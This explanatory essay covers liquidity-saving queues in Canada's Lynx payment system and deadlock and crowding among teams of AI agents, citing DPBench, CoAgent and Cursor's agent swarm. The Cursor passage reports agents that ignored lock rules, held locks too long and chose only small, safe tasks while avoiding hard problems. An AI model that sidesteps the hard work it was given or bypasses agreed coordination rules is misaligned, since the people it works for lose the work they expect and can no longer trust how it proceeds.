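LVTS, the system that Lynx replaced, used limits mainly to control credit risk. In one of its two streams, each bank decided how much every other bank could owe it. A bank's total debt could not exceed a percentage, set by the Bank of Canada, of the sum of the limits it had received. Each bank pledged collateral equal to the same percentage of the largest limit it had granted. At 30%, for example, a bank that granted limits of $100 million, $60 million and $40 million pledged $30 million, and a bank that received those three limits could owe $60 million.

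A bank could raise one of its smaller limits to $100 million without pledging more collateral, which made it easy to grant generous credit. But if a bank defaulted and its own collateral fell short, the others shared the loss according to the limits they had granted it, which gave them a reason to be careful. Lynx ended this loss sharing. Each bank now funds its own payments in full, which is safer but takes more liquidity.

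### Paying only if paid

A voluntary queue lets a bank make a payment conditional on receiving one, which a plain RTGS system doesn't allow. Martin and McAndrews (2008), in *An Economic Analysis of Liquidity-Saving Mechanisms*, point out that this is useful even if no payments offset each other in the queue, because it protects the bank from having to borrow. A bank can instead program its own computers to wait for receipts, but if its partner does the same, neither will pay first.

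Their more technical paper, *Liquidity-Saving Mechanisms* (2007), proves that such an option can also make banks worse off on average. The following numbers satisfy the conditions of its model.

Each bank owes $52 million to another bank and $48 million to a settlement institution, such as a clearing house for securities, and will receive the same two amounts. It can delay the payment to the other bank until the afternoon, but not the one to the institution. A quarter of the banks must pay the institution in the morning but receive its payment only in the afternoon, so they start the day short. Another quarter are in the opposite position, and for the remaining half the payments to and from the institution cancel out. Nine in ten payments between banks are urgent, and delaying one of these costs $4,500. Borrowing costs $100 per million. The payments between banks form one long ring, so they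 can offset each other in the queue only if every bank uses it.

Without a queue, every bank with an urgent payment sends it in the morning unless the bank starts short. A bank whose institution payments cancel out therefore has a 67.5% chance of being paid that morning. If its other payment is urgent, paying early has an expected borrowing cost of 32.5% of $5,200, or $1,690, which is much less than the cost of delay.

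If the system adds a queue, the bank can queue its payment and never have to borrow for it, but the payment will be late if no money arrives. That costs an average of 32.5% of $4,500, or about $1,460, so the bank saves roughly $230 by queueing. The other banks in its position do the same. But a queued payment puts no new money into the system, so the chance of being paid in the morning falls to 47%. Queueing now costs the bank about $2,370, and paying at once would cost even more. Across all banks, the average cost rises from about $2,190 to $2,760.

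This result depends on the model's parameter values. A queue helps if the cost of delay is very high or very low, if few payments are urgent, or if payments to settlement institutions are small. Martin and McAndrews also consider a queue that banks must commit to before they know whether they will start the day short of funds. Banks then can't choose the queue based on their balance, and the outcome is never worse than having no queue.

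### Why collateral changes the answer

*Liquidity-Saving Mechanisms in Collateral-Based RTGS Payment Systems* (Jurgilas and Martin, 2010) finds that a queue always helps. Its model has the same kinds of banks, but each bank pledges collateral at the start of the day, before it knows how much it will need, and can then borrow up to that amount for free.

The difference comes from when the bank incurs the cost of credit. In the fee model, a bank that pays early may have to borrow, a cost it could avoid by queueing. In the collateral model, the bank has already incurred that cost, and waiting won't recover it. A bank with enough collateral therefore keeps paying at once, unless the queue is certain to release its payment that morning. A bank without enough collateral queues the payment it would otherwise have delayed.

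A queue also reduces the collateral that banks need. Suppose each bank owes $80 million to another bank and $20 million to the settlement institution. Without a queue, a bank can pledge $20 million, which covers only its payment to the institution. It can pledge $60 million, which lets it pay the other bank early if the institution's money comes in first. Or it can pledge $80 million, which is enough to pay the other bank early unless it has to pay the institution first. With a queue, if the payments between banks form one long ring, every bank pledges $20 million and all the payments settle in the morning.

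Collateral alone doesn't guarantee this. In Bech's collateral game, a bank could avoid pledging anything by waiting, so the cost of collateral still affected when it paid. Jurgilas and Martin rely on the observation that banks very rarely add collateral during the day. They also assume that a bank pays extra to resubmit a payment it sent without enough funds, which makes the queue more attractive. If banks could cheaply add and withdraw collateral every hour, the guarantee would probably fail.

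Fedwire has no such queue, but Duffie (2026) discusses adding one so that the system could work with smaller reserves. Fedwire fits neither model exactly, because it now offers both collateralized credit and credit for a fee. The more banks rely on collateral, the less the fee model's warning should apply. Even with the fee model, Atalay, Martin and McAndrews (2010), in *Quantifying the benefits of a liquidity-saving mechanism*, estimated gains of hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, which they considered large compared with the likely cost of building the queue.

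### When the queue competes with the main system

The models so far allow only a morning and an afternoon. Galbiati and Soramäki (2010), in *Liquidity-saving mechanisms and bank behaviour*, simulate a whole day of payments in a system with two streams. One is ordinary RTGS. The other is a queue that uses no money and settles only payments that offset each other exactly. Each payment has an urgency between 0 and 1. At dawn, each bank decides how much money to put into the RTGS stream and how urgent a payment must be to go there. Its cost is

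price of liquidity × money provided + the sum of (urgency × delay) over its payments.

A planner minimizing total costs would send every payment through the queue if liquidity was very expensive, and through RTGS otherwise. Each stream works better when it carries more payments, so splitting payments between them weakens both. Banks acting independently usually split them anyway. They put in too little money and queue too many payments because they ignore how their money benefits other banks.

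The queue can still improve on what banks would do without it. At one moderate price of liquidity, it lowered costs by about 5%, and it saved more at higher prices. However, the comparison favors the queue, because banks without it had to hold delayed payments in their own computers until the end of the day, while real banks can release them earlier.

For a middle range of prices, the banks can also end up in a worse equilibrium, with costs 50% to 70% above those of the good one. In the bad equilibrium, they rely heavily on the queue and also put a lot of money into RTGS. Galbiati and Soramäki suggest that heavy use of the queue sustains itself, because more payments offset each other in a fuller queue. Fewer payments then go through RTGS, so each bank gets less money back and has to provide more of its own. No bank can lower its costs by changing only its own choices, so Galbiati and Soramäki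 think banks may need help to coordinate on the good equilibrium.

### Canada, September 2021

Canadian banks coordinated within weeks in Lynx, a payment system that did not let them choose which payments to queue. Lynx opened on August 30, 2021, with two streams. One is plain real-time gross settlement (RTGS), and the other is RTGS with a queue. A payment enters the queue only if the sender has too little money in that stream. It leaves when money arrives, and small payments can overtake a large one that is stuck. An algorithm called Gridlock Buster also runs periodically to find payments that offset each other.

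A bank with plenty of money therefore can't queue a payment, and Canadian banks had plenty because the Bank of Canada had been buying bonds during the pandemic. Each morning, the central bank paid their entire balances into the stream with the queue. On the first day, the banks sent 96% of their payments by value through that stream, and most settled immediately.

Some banks began to experiment that same day. One moved a large sum out of the stream at about 11 a.m., and its payments soon began to queue. Small payments cleared quickly, while large ones waited for incoming money. The bank moved money back in at about 4 p.m. and 5 p.m. to clear the rest.

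Payments Canada, which runs Lynx, held daily drop-in sessions for the banks during the first two weeks. It showed them that they were keeping a lot of money in the stream and making little use of the queue. On September 16, most of the banks cut their balances in the stream at the same time, some by as much as 95%. Four banks did not cut theirs, but three of them already held little.

The table shows daily averages from Garratt and colleagues, with two of the times converted to clock time.

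| | August 30 to September 15 | September 16 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Balances in the stream with the queue (C$ billions) | 88.2 | 12.8 |
| Liquidity used (C$ billions) | 24.9 | 21.9 |
| Share of payment value that queued | 14% | 32% |
| Value settled by Gridlock Buster (C$ billions) | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Time the average queued dollar waited | 26 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time the average dollar settled | 12:00 | 12:20 |
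| Time by which 60% of value had settled | 12:54 | 1:45 |

Garratt and colleagues report that balances fell by 76%, apparently using data up to the end of November. Over the shorter period shown here, they fell by 86%. Both figures measure the money banks kept in the stream, not the money they needed. Liquidity used, which Garratt and colleagues measure as the Bank of England did for CHAPS, fell by only C$3 billion, which could be due to chance. So the banks withdrew a lot of idle money. They also used the rest somewhat more efficiently, as the value settled per dollar of liquidity used rose significantly, by 15%.

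The often-quoted delay of about 30 minutes is how long the average queued dollar waited after the change, only 4 minutes longer than before. But more than twice as much value was queueing, and the average dollar settled about 20 minutes later. Judging by the shares and waiting times in the table, the increase in queueing explains only about 6 of those 20 minutes. The rest suggests that payments also entered the system later, although the second period covers only seven business days. The time by which 60% of value had settled moved about 50 minutes later, past the 1 p.m. target.

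### The gridlock game

Garratt and colleagues explain the banks' behavior with what they call the gridlock game. Their paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* as *How Banks Create Gridlock in Payment Systems to Save Liquidity*. In the simplest version, two banks owe each other $1 and both submit their payments to the stream with the queue. Each then decides whether to leave $1 in the stream or withdraw it. Leaving it there costs *f*, because the bank can't use it elsewhere. Withdrawing it costs *c* in management effort. If both withdraw, the payments wait briefly for the algorithm, which costs each bank *δ*. With *f* = 5 cents and *c* and *δ* at 1 cent each, one bank's costs in cents are:

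| Its choice | Other bank leaves its dollar | Other bank withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the dollar | 5 | 5 |
| Withdraw it | 1 | 2 |

Withdrawing is cheaper whatever the other bank does, as long as *δ* + *c* < *f*. Both banks therefore withdraw, and each pays 2 cents instead of 5. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the choice that is best for each bank is also best for both, because even when the banks withhold their money, their payments are still in the queue, where the algorithm can match them.

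With *n* banks that each owe $1 to every other bank, a bank withdraws if

*c* < (*n* − 1)(*f* − *δ*).

Withdrawing money takes the same effort however many payments a bank has, so a busy bank has more to gain from it. If some banks leave their money in because withdrawing takes too much effort, the others have more reason to withdraw, because they can pay with what those banks send them. When *m* banks withdraw, each delays only its payments to the other *m* − 1, and the condition becomes *c* < (*n* − 1)*f* − (*m* − 1)*δ*. The paper's formula for this case instead uses the number of banks that leave money in, which contradicts its own two-bank example.

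The game explains why the new behavior lasted, but it fits the facts of 2021 only loosely. Banks had more money than they could use, and they moved much of what they withdrew into their own accounts in the other Lynx stream, so it isn't obvious what withdrawing it saved them. Banks also told Garratt and colleagues that withdrawing money limits their exposure if another bank stops sending payments. Many of them submit payments automatically, so a large balance can run down before anyone notices.

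Offsetting also played a smaller role than in the game. After the change, Gridlock Buster settled only about 8% of the value that queued. The other payments mostly waited until the sender received money or moved some into its account.

### Was it abuse?

The banks deliberately created the shortage that the queue was meant to relieve. But the operator had pointed out that they were barely using the queue, and they submitted their payments instead of holding them back in their own computers. Queued payments took no longer to settle, on average, than before. On this evidence, the banks used the system efficiently, though the measured gain was modest. The least convincing part is the free ride that the game predicts at the expense of banks that leave their money in. The game also has no separate cost term for customers whose payments arrive later.

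The same behavior would be more dangerous if the banks could not put the money back. In September 2021, they could return it with a single transfer. If the banks had lent it out, or if the Bank of Canada had created much less of it, a jam could have lasted until somebody found new funds. Offsetting would not have been enough to clear the jam if most payments still needed incoming money.

An outage at a large bank would also be harder to absorb. If a bank that normally receives a fifth of all payments could no longer send any, other banks would owe it about C$37 billion in a day at that month's volumes. That is less than half of what the stream held before September 16 but almost three times what it held afterward. Low balances would limit how much each healthy bank could lose to the bank with the outage, but payments among the healthy banks could stop sooner.

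The practice also makes trouble harder to spot. If a bank must run short of funds to use the queue, a long queue may mean that the bank is saving liquidity or that it has none. Garratt and colleagues recommend letting banks queue payments whatever their balance, with instructions for when to release them. Banks could then save liquidity without emptying their accounts, and an empty account would again be a useful warning.

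## Do AI agents lock up when each holds what another needs?

When payments stalled in Lynx, a bank could restart them with any money it had, because one dollar is as good as another. But AI agents often wait for one particular thing, such as a file that another agent is editing. If the other agent is waiting for a file that the first one holds, neither can continue. Computer scientists worked out decades ago how to prevent these circular waits, but AI agents still get stuck in them, and the standard solutions suit some agent tasks better than others.

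### Four conditions

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that must all hold:

1. Only one party at a time can use a resource.
2. Each party keeps what it has while it waits for more.
3. Nobody can take a resource away before its holder has finished with it.
4. The parties form a ring, in which each holds something that the next one has requested.

Suppose one coding agent has locked the file *orders* and needs *billing*, while another has locked *billing* and needs *orders*. Neither can continue, because each holds one file while waiting for the other and won't release the one it has. Changing either behavior would prevent the deadlock. The agents could request both files at once and start only when both are free, though files might then sit unused for long periods. Or an agent that can't get its second file could release the first, but this wastes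 little work only if the agent hasn't done much on that file yet.

The third option is to make every agent take files in a fixed order, such as alphabetical. Both agents then try to take *billing* first. The one that gets it can go on to take *orders*, while the other waits without holding anything. This works for any number of agents and files. In a ring, each agent would be waiting for a file later in the order than the one it holds, so the files would have to come later and later around the ring and still return to the first one, which is impossible.

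Software can also break rings after they form. *SyncPlan* (2026), a system for directing teams of AI agents, tracks which agent is waiting for which. It checks for a ring at every time step, and if it finds one, a central coordinator makes a new plan.

According to Coffman and colleagues, a ring proves that the parties are stuck only if each resource is unique. If a resource has several identical units, someone outside the ring may return one and free everyone. Money is an extreme case because a payment or loan from any source can rescue a bank.

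### Why simultaneous settlement doesn't help

A central bank can free a ring of payments by settling them together, but swapping files wouldn't free the two coding agents, because each needs both files at once. There is only one of each file, so only one agent can work at a time.

Coffman and colleagues also describe a traffic jam that is closer to gridlock among banks, in which four cars block one another around a square. Each car wants the next space instead of its own, so all four could advance if they moved at the same time. Simultaneous exchange works when the parties are ready to give up what they hold, but if they need both that and what they are waiting for, one of them has to back off.

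### The dining philosophers

The classic example comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who set an early version as an exam exercise in 1965. In his *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors. Each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same time, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

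A fixed order solves this too. The forks are numbered 0 to 4, and everyone picks up the lower-numbered fork first. The philosopher between forks 4 and 0 then starts with the opposite hand from the other four, so that philosopher and a neighbor both reach for fork 0 first. Whoever loses waits without a fork. Fork 4 has the highest number, so whoever takes it already holds another fork and can eat, then release both.

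Dijkstra's own solution lets a philosopher eat only when neither neighbor is eating. He also describes a central version, in which a "secretary" tracks all the philosophers and decides whom to wake. The philosophers can't all end up waiting on each other in a ring, but one could still starve if the two neighbors took turns eating. Preventing that requires another rule, such as giving priority to those who have waited longest.

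### The banker's algorithm

A central allocator can also prevent circular waits by refusing requests that might lead to one. In *Cooperating sequential processes*, Dijkstra compares such an allocator to a banker who lends from a fixed stock of money to customers who have each stated the most they will need. In his example, two programs share 100 interchangeable pages of computer memory.

| | Most it may need | Safe: holds | Safe: may still need | Unsafe: holds | Unsafe: may still need |
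|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Program 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 21 | 39 |
| Unused pages | | 40 | | 38 | |

The allocator looks for a program that could finish using only the unused pages, counts that program's pages as unused too, and then looks for the next. If every program can finish this way, the state is safe. In the safe state above, the 40 unused pages cover everything Program 1 may still need. Once Program 1 finishes, 80 pages are free, which is more than enough for Program 2.

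Now both programs ask for one more page. If the allocator granted both requests, 38 pages would remain and each program might need 39 more. Neither program would be stuck yet, and one might return some pages early, but the allocator could no longer guarantee that both would finish. It therefore grants one request and delays the other. A simpler rule would be to run programs together only if their combined maximum needs fit within the total. Here those needs add up to 140 pages, so the two programs would have to run one after the other.

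The algorithm requires each borrower to state its maximum need in advance, and to finish and return everything. Course notes from the University of Virginia report no known use of it in modern software, partly because such maximums are often hard to compute. Many AI agents would have the same problem. For example, an agent repairing a program finds out which files it needs by reading the code. The algorithm is better suited to a shared computing budget, where somebody can set each agent's maximum before it starts.

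### Five AI agents at the table

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the philosophers. In each game, five agents running on the same model had up to 30 steps. At each step, every agent chose to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it held or wait. An agent with both forks ate and put them back. The agents were warned in their instructions about getting stuck and asked to maximize the group's meals.

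A game failed if, at the end of any step, all the forks were taken and nobody had two, or if time ran out before everyone had eaten the target number of meals. The table shows results for games without communication, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Player | Failures, all acting at once | Failures, taking turns | Group meals per step, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.3% (5–30) | 0% | 0.30 |
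| GPT-5.2 | 25% (11–47) | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (34–74) | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% (48–86) | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59–88) | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% (74–97) | 0% | 0.15 |

Random players did well because they rarely all made the same choice. Agents that run on the same model and see the same situation tend to reason alike, so they reach for the same side.

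The failure rates measure lost work poorly. Claude and Grok failed at least twice as often as GPT-5.2 but ate about as many meals. The test counts a jam at a single step as a failure, but an agent can still release its fork at the next step, so some of these jams may have been temporary. When agents took turns, Claude's failures were mostly time-outs. It spent about 36% of its moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini, and no agent released a fork.

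### What ended the jams

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the setting for Gemini, which had failed most often.

| Change | Failures | Group meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to predict what neighbors will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 0.28 |
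| Rule on which fork to grab first | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

Under the grabbing rule, even-numbered agents were to start with the right fork and odd-numbered agents with the left. This prevents the ring in the same way as a single numbered order does, because some neighbors now compete for their first fork. Of all the five-agent settings, this one produced the most meals but shared them least evenly. Showing the agents what had happened over the last three or five steps made no clear difference.

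One round of messages failed because the philosophers have to do different things. In the bank game, a promise to pay early can work because both banks want to do the same thing. If all five philosophers announce that they will take the left fork, each has a reason to change its plan, but if they all switch to the right fork they are stuck again. A second round lets them see who has changed, and a third lets them adjust. Hasan and BusiReddyGari likewise conclude that one round is too short for the agents to settle on different roles. Three rounds were evidently enough, even though the agents still did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

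The published prompts suggest another possible reason. Only the longer discussions used a separate prompt asking the agents to share their plans before acting. With one round, the agents seem to have written their message and chosen their action in the same reply, so a neighbor could have read the message only after both had acted. According to the paper's description, though, the messages arrived before the action. If the prompts are more accurate, the one-round result reflects late messages more than short discussions.

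The result for ten agents doesn't mean larger groups are safer in general. At a round table, a circular wait has to include every agent. If each agent had an independent 80% chance of grabbing left on the first step, all five would do so 33% of the time, and all ten only 11%. In shared code, two agents and two files are enough for a circular wait, so adding agents creates more pairs that could get stuck.

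The experiments were also small, with 20 to 30 games per setting. Even after no failures in 20 games, the true failure rate could be as high as 16%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the rules and longer discussions only on Gemini, and newer models have replaced all five models tested. The results show that the setting can matter as much as the model, but they are a poor guide to how often today's agents would lock up.

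### Two agents on a live system

In a later experiment with more realistic tasks, *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents ten combinations of office and server-maintenance work, chosen to make the agents interfere with each other. It ran each combination ten times under several sets of rules.

Under two-phase locking, a standard database method, an agent needs a shared lock to read something and an exclusive lock to change it. It keeps every lock until it has finished. The agents fell into a circular wait 0.81 times per run on average. In one case, the first agent was repairing several services that ran the wrong software, while the second was setting up a trial copy of one of them. Both began by reading widely, taking shared locks, which several agents can hold on the same thing at once. Then the first tried to change a service that the second had read, and the second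 tried to add its copy to a list that the first had read. After about 16 seconds, each was waiting for the other to release a lock.

The system detected the ring, undid the second agent's work and made that agent start over. The run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds for doing the two jobs one after the other. Across all ten combinations, locking cut running time by only about 4%. Running the agents with no coordination was about 1.5 times as fast as running them in turn, but only 13% of the results were correct.

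Locks cause longer delays among AI agents than among ordinary database programs because agents think slowly. Yang, Li and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that a model may reason for seconds or minutes between actions that take milliseconds. If an agent keeps its locks while it thinks, any other agent that needs the locked data has to wait. If it doesn't lock what it has read, other agents may change that data before it acts. For example, an agent may write code that calls a function by its old name just after another agent has renamed it.

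Lyu and colleagues propose ranking the agents in a fixed order before they start, instead of ordering the files. When a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, the lower-ranked agent gets a notice and repairs whatever depended on it. Notices never go the other way, so no ring can form. The work went 1.4 times as fast as when the agents ran in turn, but there were about 5% fewer correct results because agents sometimes misjudged whether a notice mattered to them. The tasks were built to conflict, so neither this speedup nor the rate of 0.81 measures what happens in everyday work.

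### Twenty coding agents and one lock

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had trouble with locks while trying to build a web browser with a large team of agents. It publicized the experiment in January 2026, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). At first, all agents had equal status and used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. An agent had to lock this file before changing it.

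Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock on a shared file too long or forgot to release it, others failed while holding it, and some changed the file without locking it. Cursor gave the agents more instructions about locks, but this didn't help, Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

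The main problem was that Cursor's agents didn't reliably release the lock. Taking locks in a fixed order and the banker's algorithm both assume that agents will release them. Most of this was not a circular wait, because two agents can't form a ring with a single lock. An agent can still block itself by waiting for a lock it already holds, and Cursor's agents did try to take locks they already held.

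In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents claim files through a tool that rejects a claim if another agent already has the file. However, an agent could still hold one file while it keeps asking for another.

Cursor first replaced the locks with a rule that let agents read freely but rejected an edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That reduced the waiting, but the agents then chose small, safe tasks, and none took on the hard problems. In the final design, planners divide the work into tasks for workers. Each worker edits its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers, and reports back when it finishes.

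Separate copies remove the first of the four conditions, since two agents no longer need the same file at the same time. Conflicts appear later, when the system combines the copies. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which a team with separate copies scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% for a team without them and 57.2% for a single agent. But this works only for things that can be copied. The agents in Lyu and colleagues' server tasks were changing a single live system, and a bank account can't be copied either.

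The new design reached about 1,000 code changes an hour and ran for a week. Cursor had also tried having a central agent check and merge every change, but with hundreds of workers that agent became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it. Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors and accepted a small, steady number of mistakes to fix later. This is the company's own account, and it switched to newer models along the way, so the gain may not have come from the new structure alone.

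Contention persisted in a later, much faster version, where planners blocked one another with competing edits, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Cursor responded by having agents record their decisions in shared design documents and adding a neutral agent to settle conflicts between changes.

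## What happens when many AI agents react alike to the same information?

Locks and queues force agents to take turns, but many shared resources have neither. Agents may have to pick a server, a road or a charging slot at the same time, without seeing what the others pick. If they run on similar models and read the same report, they may all crowd onto one option or all avoid it.

### The El Farol problem

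The economist Brian Arthur described the basic difficulty in 1994, using a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. A group of people decide separately whether to go there one night. Going is more fun than staying home if fewer than 60% of them go, and less fun if more do. If a newspaper predicts a quiet night and everyone believes it, everyone goes and the bar is packed. If it predicts a crowd, everyone stays home and the bar is empty. Either way, the prediction is wrong because people acted on it.

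In the banks' stag hunt, a prediction comes true if everyone believes it, because each bank does best by copying the others. The El Farol problem is what economists call a congestion game, in which each person does best by doing what most of the others don't.

Random choice helps. Suppose seven agents share a resource that can serve three of them, and each independently requests it with probability 3/7, so that they make three requests on average. Let *P*(*a*) be the chance of exactly *a* requests. The chance of an overload is

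1 − *P*(0) − *P*(1) − *P*(2) − *P*(3) = 1 − 0.020 − 0.104 − 0.235 − 0.294 ≈ 34.7%.

Now suppose all seven reason identically, so that with probability 3/7 they all request it and otherwise none do.

| Outcome | Independent choices | Identical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Overload (more than three requests) | 34.7% | 42.9% |
| All seven request | 0.3% | 42.9% |
| Exactly three request | 29.4% | 0% |
| Nobody requests | 2.0% | 57.1% |

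When agents react alike, overloads become only somewhat more frequent but much more severe. If the agents choose independently, nearly two thirds of overloads exceed capacity by just one request. Identical agents always either exceed it by four requests or leave all of it unused.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the general formula. If *N* agents each request with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is *ρ*, the variance of the number of requests is

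*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

In the example, the variance rises from about 1.7 when *ρ* is 0 to 12 when *ρ* is 1. But a higher variance doesn't always mean more frequent overloads. If the resource could serve only one agent and each requested it with probability 1/7, independent agents would overload it 26% of the time and identical agents only 14%, because usually none of the identical agents would request it. The overload rate is therefore misleading unless one also knows how much capacity went unused.

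### Do better models overload a resource less?

Mori and Johnson had language models play this game in 43 runs with three or four agents each. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players, and saw how many agents had made requests in recent rounds. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was room or holding back when there wasn't, and otherwise lost one. With four agents and a capacity of two, large models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. The rate was 53.8% for smaller models from the same companies, and would be 31.25% for agents flipping coins.

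This is weak evidence that better models are worse at sharing. The runs also differed in the personalities the agents were prompted with and in how much randomness the program added, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge. The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with their other results. An overload takes requests from at least three of the four agents, so at that rate the average agent must have contributed to one in at least 54% of rounds. Yet they place 19 of the 20 large-model agents from four-agent runs in a cluster whose members contributed to an overload in only 21% of rounds on average.

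The coin flip is also a demanding standard, because the scoring didn't reward agents for avoiding overloads. If all four agents request independently with the same probability, the only probability at which none can gain by changing its own is about 65%, and overloads then occur in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as self-interested players would.

The prompts mattered more than the size of the model. When three agents shared a resource with a capacity of one, agents prompted to be cautious overloaded it in 25% of rounds, compared with 89% for agents prompted to be optimistic. However, across all runs, the agents that requested least went an average of 74 rounds in a row without getting the resource.

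*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents at capacities from one to six. The agents used versions of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, released between 2019 and 2023, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards and can't reason about the game. Each model continued a list of recent request counts, and a program turned its forecast into a probability that the agent would make a request. A setting determined whether the agent followed the forecast or went against it. In the versions with learning, this setting changed in response to results.

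Diversity and learning helped or hurt depending on how scarce the resource was. When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, groups that combined different models with learning overloaded the resource more often than the simplest group. Groups of identical models with learning did worst, because all seven agents could end up acting alike. When capacity was well above half, groups with both diversity and learning had almost no overloads.

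Johnson also let agents sort themselves into factions with similar settings. In groups of 15, this cut overloads by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population, but raised them by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%. Groups of seven typically split into two factions of three and one agent on its own, which limited how many could act together. Even when capacity was ample, only about three or four agents made requests, so some of it went unused.

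The paper's title goes further than this experiment supports. The simplest group contained no working language model, and each of its agents flipped a coin weighted to match the capacity. Under scarcity, this well-tuned coin beat small language models, which is little evidence of whether a more intelligent model would do worse than a less intelligent one.

### A warning that keeps a road empty

A better test of shared information holds the model fixed and changes only the message. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning, chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. If *n* of *N* travelers take a road, the trip lasts 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, and independent coin flips would average 60.8 minutes. The experiment was run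 ten times with each of four messages.

| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Almost all switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | Many switched, with smaller swings |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 | Stayed near an even split |
| The same tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 | About 96% stayed on one road |

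After the warning, nearly every agent avoided the recommended road, expecting a crowd there. The road stayed almost empty, so the next day's message recommended it again. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the trip on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would have needed only 26.4. Almost any agent could therefore have gained by acting alone, unlike a bank in the stag hunt, which can't gain by paying early while the others wait. The jam was still there after 100 rounds only because the agents all made the same wrong forecast about one another.

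The prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this. But the tip alone worked well with the same prompts.

Warning only some of the agents helped. When agents saw yesterday's travel times, about 70% chose the road that had been less crowded. When they saw the warning, about 4% did. If a share *w* of them sees the warning and the rest see the times, the split should be even when

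0.70(1 − *w*) + 0.04*w* = 0.50,

so *w* is about 0.3. In groups of 20, warning five agents cut the average trip from 71 to 65 minutes, while warning all 20 raised it to 95.

The warning had less effect on other models, adding only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. More reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning, but GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even with the tip alone, and averaged 92 minutes.

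Even the format of a message can change how a group of agents behaves. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, had agents move around a circle after reading the others' positions. Every group of GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries, but none did when given histograms. Claude agents showed the reverse pattern at the stronger of two settings.

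Groups of people handled the road game easily. Twelve groups of 20 averaged about 62 minutes, both with the travel times and with the tip and warning. Some people tended to follow the reports and others tended to avoid the recommended road, and these habits roughly cancelled out. Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and GPT agents in groups of 20, all of whom saw the warning.

| AI agents in the group | Average trip, everyone (minutes) | People | AI agents |
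|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With ten agents, the group's average trip time looks nearly ideal, but the agents' trips were 9 minutes longer than the people's. If agents like these acted for customers, the customers would bear the delay.

### Why does recovered capacity stay idle?

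Agents can also avoid a resource because their information is out of date. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and four rounds to finish it on one of two servers. Server B could process two jobs a round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then process six a round. The agents' status report was two rounds old, so it still listed server A as unavailable after the server had recovered.

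In one test, a program sent every agent to B for the first two rounds, which left 12 unfinished jobs. A was then working again, and the agents chose for themselves. In 1,152 choices, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never picked A.

The researchers then added a 69-word note saying that A might start out unavailable, recover once and stay available. The note didn't say when A would recover or tell agents to try it. With a detailed report that dated each server's status separately, 58% of Luna's choices and 99% of Haiku's went to A. With a compact report, only about 1% did. But when agents made all their own choices and saw how many requests had succeeded, adding the note to the compact report cut Luna's missed deadlines from 61% to 7%. A reminder of similar length about rules the agents already had cut them only to 52%.

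An old report is therefore much less harmful if agents know what could have changed since someone made it. But once they know that a server has recovered, they may all rush to it. In another test, nine jobs remained with one round to go, and every agent saw a record of a successful request at A. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

Sending seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs. If all nine go to A, only six jobs are completed and B is idle. Agents choosing independently could complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, by each choosing A with a probability of about 74%.

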